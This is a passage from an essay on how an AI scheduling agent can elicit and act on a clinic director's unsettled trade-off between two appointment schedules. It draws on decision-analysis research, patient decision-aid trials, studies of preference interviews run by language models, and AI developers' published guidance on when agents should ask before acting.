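The permission can reasonably cover the act the agent described. If the agent asked fairly, had no stake in the answer and left the director free to change course, it may adopt schedule B. This case is stronger because B is better than the present schedule at every weight the director takes seriously. The permission also covers ordinary steps such as moving appointments. It does not cover a different version of B, discovered while making the bookings, in which the unlucky patient waits 80 days. If the agent knows its own wording produced the reply, it should tell the director before acting, because the director would otherwise be unknowingly approving the agent's choice.

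Similar acts need more caution. Even though the director is unsure of the weight, the agent may make a change that is better than B under any weight, such as shortening the longest wait from 60 days to 50 while everyone else waits no longer than before. But the agent should ask again before choosing a plan for booking scans, because the director allowed one schedule without adopting a weight and may favor the other side of the trade-off by then.

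A standing rule, such as "always choose the lowest average wait", goes well beyond the director's hesitant answer about one case. Treating that answer as a general policy would make the director's preference seem clearer than it is, which is a mistake that asking a question can lead to. To authorise a rule, the director would have to consider it as a rule, including cases where it gives unwelcome results.

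Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that rule and order fast food. It is hard to say which instruction the assistant should follow, because Alice made the rule to control her later choices. The director who said "B, I suppose" made no such rule, so if the director asks for A next month, the agent should change the schedule.

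## Helping someone reach an answer, and acting without one

A director who has said "B, I suppose" may want help reaching an answer they could defend to patients and staff. Most methods of asking about preferences are designed to record an answer with as little interference as possible. A few are designed to help people construct their answer carefully, on the assumption that they will construct it anyway.

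Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, proposed a method of this kind for putting a money value on damage to nature. Economists usually estimated such values by describing damage, such as a polluted lake, and asking people how much they would pay to clean it up. Gregory and colleagues thought that people cared strongly about lakes but had no sum of money in mind. They cite an experiment in which people rated deaths from 34 causes as multiples of a standard loss to society, which was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. Both groups gave almost the same multiples. The first group rated a death caused by alcohol at 0.91 times its standard loss, and the second at 0.89 times. The groups agreed on which deaths were worse, but the dollar values their answers implied differed by a factor of about 100.

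If the sum doesn't exist until someone asks for it, survey designers are working as architects and not as archaeologists. The proposed method has four steps:

1. An analyst asks several small groups of affected people what matters to them, and organises their concerns into one list.
2. The groups score the possible outcomes on each concern and give the concerns weights.
3. The analyst combines the scores and weights into a total value.
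4. The analyst varies the weights to see which of them change the result.

Fewer than a hundred people would take part, compared with hundreds or thousands in an ordinary survey, but they would think about the question for much longer. The method also separates facts from values. Scientists say how many fish a pollutant will kill, and citizens say how much the loss matters. At the clinic, doctors could estimate how many patients would get worse during a 60-day wait, and the director would then judge how much weight to give those patients. As far as Gregory and colleagues knew, nobody had yet used the method to value environmental damage.

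In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) called for a "building code", a set of guidelines to prevent common faults in the way people construct preferences. They added that the code should depend on whether the purpose is prediction or design. An agent that wants to predict what the director will say in a rushed staff meeting should ask in similarly rushed conditions. The answer can be an excellent prediction but a poor basis for a decision, so the agent should remove the rush if it wants to help the director design a good schedule.

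### Working out the director's weight

The agent would first warn the director that people's first lists of concerns usually leave out about half, and then ask for the director's own list. It might also need to give examples or explanations, as with COPREF's shoppers. Suppose the final list has three items: the wait for the nineteen ordinary patients, the wait for the unlucky twentieth, and the phone calls receptionists must make to move appointments. The agent would then check whether each item matters independently of the others. If a 60-day wait seems worse to the director when everyone else waits 9 days than when they wait 30, the director also cares about the gap between patients, and that should go on the list.

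Next, the director needs to see the range of possible outcomes. The director can't usefully say how important the longest wait is without knowing how much it could vary. Across the present schedule and the two new ones, the ordinary wait ranges from about 9.5 to 30 days, and the longest from 18 to 60. The agent then keeps these ranges fixed, because a weight set for one range would be wrong for another.

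The director can now set a weight by comparing a longer wait for one patient with shorter waits for the others. Starting from schedule A, the agent asks how much shorter the nineteen ordinary waits would have to be to make up for one patient's wait rising from 18 days to 60. The director says seven days each. That saves 133 days in total against an increase of 42, so the weight is about 3.2. Schedule B shortens the ordinary waits by about eight and a half days each, more than the seven required, so the director should choose B.

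The agent then asks the question another way. If the ordinary wait stays at nine and a half days, how long could the twentieth patient wait before B was no better than A? The director says 50 days. The ordinary patients save 162 days in total and the twentieth waits 32 days longer, which gives a weight of about 5.1. By this answer, the director should choose A.

To reconcile the two answers, the agent shows the director both and explains what each implies. The director might decide on reflection that seven days was too few and 50 days slightly too strict, and change them to nine and 55. The weights would then be about 4.1 and 4.4, which both favour A. If the director instead stands by the original answers, the agent should report a range from 3.2 to 5.1 rather than average the two. The average would be about 4.1, which favours A, but the director would not have made that judgment.

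Gregory and colleagues recommend many such consistency checks. Suppose the director says that the full range of ordinary waits matters twice as much as the full range of longest waits, which in turn matters four times as much as the full range of phone calls. The range of ordinary waits should then matter eight times as much as the range of phone calls, and the agent can ask the director whether it does. Varying the weights at the end would probably show that the phone calls cannot change the result. The director could then stop considering them and spend the remaining time on the longest waits.

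There is little direct evidence on how well such procedures work. In *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, people learn the type of question, then practise on a familiar decision before turning to the real one. Two managers of oyster habitats tried the procedure, and their weights appeared to be free of the prominence effect. That is encouraging, but two people are too few to show how often the procedure would work.

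Practice can also influence the answer. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference*, the proceedings of a workshop held in 2000, Payne and Schkade asked people what they would pay for each of five environmental programmes, including preventing oil spills and returning red wolves to the Great Smoky Mountains. People offered much more for a programme when it came first than when it came later, even though they knew from the start that there would be five. Apparently they had to put a price on one programme before they took the others seriously as competing uses for their money, so a practice question might have helped. But the opening programme also affected the total. People offered more for the other three programmes when they valued oil spills first and wolves second than when the order was reversed. If the clinic's agent starts with a practice case about a very long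 wait, that case could affect how much weight the director later gives to a 60-day wait.

### Decision aids for patients

Researchers have tested this kind of help far more in medicine than in environmental policy. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that explain the options and their likely results, often with an exercise to help patients work out what matters to them. In the 2024 update of their Cochrane review, Dawn Stacey and colleagues pooled 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests than people who had the usual care, and were nearly twice as likely to judge risks accurately. They also scored about 8 points better on a 100-point scale of how clear they felt about their values.

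People who feel clearer may only feel more confident, so the evidence on their choices matters more. In the 21 trials that measured it, people who used an aid were 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. The reviewers had moderate confidence in this result. But researchers learn a patient's values by asking, so someone who forms a value while using the aid and then acts on it counts as a success, even if a different aid would have led them to a different value. Aids also improve knowledge, which helps a choice count as informed. In the 22 trials that measured regret, people who used an aid regretted their decisions about as much as those who did not. Decision aids clearly leave people better informed, but the evidence that they lead to better choices when two values conflict is weaker.

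A 2021 meta-analysis by Holly Witteman and colleagues found that exercises for clarifying values reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' stated values, but only by a few percentage points. Exercises that collect patients' weights and calculate which option best fits those weights did better on this measure than other kinds. This modestly supports taking the director through the calculation, though part of the advantage may arise because a patient who has just seen which option fits their weights can easily choose it.

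### Interviews by language models

Unlike a leaflet, a language model can adapt its questions to each person. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) call this approach GATE (generative active task elicitation) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They tested it with 388 participants in preregistered experiments, whose plans they published in advance. Some people spent up to five minutes writing down what they wanted. Others spent that time answering questions that GPT-4 made up as it went along, and a few labelled existing examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to a set of test cases.

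The three topics were which articles people would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of characters look like email addresses. The researchers scored how much the predictions improved over the five minutes, so methods that improved them quickly did better. Open-ended questions did better than written descriptions for articles and email addresses. For stealing bread, the topic closest to the clinic's conflict of values, open-ended questions did about as well as written descriptions. Participants generally found being interviewed no more demanding than writing, and reported that it raised considerations they had not thought of. The model dates from 2023, so a current model's questions might be better.

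Li and colleagues also report that the interviews did not shift people's preferences. They found that a similar share of people answered "yes" to each test case after an interview as after writing alone. The interviews therefore probably did not push people strongly in one direction, but they could have moved some people towards "yes" and others towards "no" without changing the overall share.

A more reflective interview did change some people's views. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), 21 participants watched a simulated character pick apples on a small grid divided into orchards with different owners. They judged whether the character was behaving respectfully and explained why. A language model, GPT-3.5, then guessed which features each person was relying on and suggested others to consider. Participants could respond and revise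 their earlier judgments, and a third of them did so. The participants then labelled 50 new scenes, and the researchers used some of these to test the model's predictions.

After the reflective dialogue, the model predicted 68% of judgments correctly, adjusted for how common each answer was, compared with 59% for a version without the dialogue. In a second study, which gave nine people dilemmas about self-driving cars, the figures were 65% and 53%. But simple statistical models trained on 30 of each person's own labels reached 79% in that study, so dialogue was not always the best way to predict what people would say.

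In interviews afterwards, several participants in the apple study said the model's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit of reflection, and it may well be. It also complicates the comparison, because participants labelled the test scenes after the dialogue. If the dialogue had changed someone's definition, a model that had not seen the dialogue would be using an outdated one.

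Ellis and Huang found that an AI agent can predict a person's choices as well from very few hard choices as from written instructions. With no information about a person, their agent predicted 65% of that person's later choices between lotteries. Two easy choices raised this to 68%, and two hard ones matched the 71% it achieved with written instructions. Easy choices reveal little because most people make the same ones. The clinic's agent would learn almost nothing by asking whether the director prefers B to the present 30-day wait. It would learn more by asking the director to compare B with a 17-day wait for everyone and then with a 19-day wait, because the break-even weights, about 3.3 and 4.4, are both within the director's range.

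Among participants for whom one method was more accurate, only 56% picked that method, which was not reliably better than guessing. When the two methods led to different predictions, an agent with both kinds of information followed the written instructions 67% of the time if it ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and 49% of the time if it ran on GPT-5.4. Two directors who gave the same conflicting information to different assistants could therefore end up with different schedules.

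All three studies measured prediction, so a participant who made up a view of bread theft during the interview and repeated it five minutes later would count as a success. Under Payne and colleagues' distinction, such results are little evidence of whether an interview helps someone design a schedule they would still endorse after a year.

### More questions, more influence

An agent that asks ten questions has ten chances to sway the answer instead of one. It decides which concern comes up first, which example the director practises on, and which contradictions to point out. It could easily question every answer that favours A and accept every answer that favours B.

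Gregory and colleagues concede that their method would affect people's values, as every method does, and that they cannot know exactly how. They reply that the analyst records each step, so other people can examine it. In an ordinary survey, nobody knows what a respondent was thinking about when they wrote down a sum. At the clinic, a colleague could read that the director said seven days and then 50, and see how the agent presented the contradiction.

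The reply works well against loaded questions and selective challenges, which a careful reader can spot, but less well against the effects of order. The record of a person who valued oil spills first would have looked normal. Payne and Schkade found the effect only because other people had valued the programmes in a different order. The clinic has one director, but the deputy could go through the same steps in reverse order, with an agent that has not seen the first conversation. If they reached different weights, the director would have a reason to look again at both records. This takes too much time to be worth doing for minor decisions, such as the colour of the waiting room.

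The agent should also tell the director what kind of help it is offering. Gregory (2002), in *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions*, argues that the key is to get people's permission to use these techniques openly. An agent could say, "You may not have a settled view on this. I can take you through some comparisons, but they may affect what you decide." The agent learns something useful even if the director declines.

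### When no answer comes

Even after a good procedure, the director may have a range of weights that includes the break-even figure, or the director may refuse to go through the procedure at all. Gregory notes that people facing a hard trade-off sometimes refuse to answer, give a meaningless reply, or say that elected officials should decide. The agent still has to book appointments for the patients who phone in the meantime.

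The agent can start by dropping any option that is worse than another on every count. A schedule under which everyone waits 21 days is worse for every patient than A, so the director does not need to consider it. The agent needs no weights for this, but it does need a complete list of concerns. If the 21-day schedule is the only one that spares the nurses from weekend shifts, it is not worse on every count. The agent cannot use this test to choose between A and B, since each is better for some patients.

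Reversible steps are attractive because the director can still form a view later. But Schedule B is only partly reversible. The agent can change the booking system back in minutes, but a patient who has already waited 50 days cannot get those days back. So the agent should check not only whether it can undo its own action, but also whom a mistake would harm before anyone corrected it.

A trial limits how many people bear that burden. The clinic could try B at one site for a month, but the full results would take longer, because a patient who books on the last day may wait another 60 days. The trial may also be too small to reveal rare harm. If 200 patients book during the month, ten of them have long waits, and each of those ten has a one in twenty chance of getting seriously worse, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of them does. Even a perfect trial would not settle how the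 director weighs the outcomes. The agent should agree on an end date and a standard for success beforehand, or the trial may become permanent because nobody stops it.

Keeping the present schedule is the worst choice at this clinic, even though it feels cautious. Whether the director's weight should be three or five, the loss from doing nothing is at least six times the loss from picking the wrong new schedule.

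Suppose the choice will affect bookings over the next year. Picking A or B by tossing a coin is worse than picking the better one by half the difference between them on average, which is 18 weighted days for every twenty patients at a weight of three and 24 at a weight of five. Keeping the present schedule while the director thinks is worse than the better choice by 300 or 288 weighted days, respectively, for as long as the thinking lasts. Even if the director were certain to find the right answer, the coin toss would do less harm once the thinking had taken more than about three weeks at a weight of three, or a month at a weight of five. Sleeping on the decision would therefore do little harm, but a six-month consultation would do more harm than tossing a coin. The result could be different if the present schedule were nearly as good as the new ones, or if a wrong choice could not be undone.

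Delay can last much longer than anyone intends. After a 1980 law, the United States spent more than $600 million encouraging groups of states to agree on where to store low-level radioactive waste. Gregory reports that by 2002 none of these efforts had succeeded, and most of the waste was still where it was produced or in temporary storage. He attributes many such failures to a reluctance to face the trade-offs. Leaving the waste where it was also put people at risk, but no one had to take responsibility for choosing to do so.

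The director could instead pass the decision to a body with authority over it, such as the clinic's board. This makes sense when the question is one of policy, or when the patients who would have to wait have representatives on the board. But board members may have no settled view either, and their vote could depend just as much on how the agent describes the schedules. People can also pass a decision upwards to avoid blame. Gregory cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's prediction that politicians facing a taboo trade-off will often try to delay the choice or conceal their part in it.

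If someone has to act before any of this produces an answer, the agent can pick a schedule if it has permission to. Schedule A is the natural choice, because nobody would wait longer than they do now, whereas under B one patient's wait would double. But choosing A for this reason means treating making one patient worse off as more serious than failing to help nineteen others, which is a value judgment. The agent should therefore tell the director that it has chosen A, why, what the clinic gives up by not adopting B, and when it will raise the question again. It can also invite corrections, as REVOIR does. Recording that "the director chose A" would be false and would make the choice harder to reopen.

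Picking is riskier when the same AI model works for many clinics. If it decides every unsettled case in favour of the unluckiest patient, it will in effect set a policy on waiting times that no director or health authority has adopted. Tossing a coin would avoid this uniform bias, but few directors would want to justify a coin toss to the patient who waits 60 days.

### Guidance from AI developers

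Anthropic and OpenAI have both published guidance on when their models should ask and when they should carry on. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic notes that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time. It suggests that the model find a way to put a question to someone, or make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working in the meantime. But it asks for special caution before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile.

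OpenAI gives similar guidance in the 2025 versions of its *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the spec, models should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of interrupting the user, and state any important assumptions they make. Agents should also work within an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the side effects the user will accept and when the agent should stop and check. They should keep side effects small and favour reversible steps.

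The main difference is that OpenAI puts more emphasis on agreeing limits beforehand, while Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment at the time. Limits agreed beforehand give the user more control over trade-offs they can foresee, but the clinic's director could not have set a limit on long waits before knowing that the agent might create them. The model's judgment can cover a newly discovered trade-off if the model notices it. Adopting schedule B deletes nothing and spends no money, so an agent that looks only for obviously destructive steps might adopt it without asking.

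Both companies mainly treat a pause as a way to find out what the user wants. Neither gives much guidance on what an agent should do if it asks and the user doesn't know. An agent that carefully followed either company's document could still take "B, I suppose" as a statement of what the user wants.
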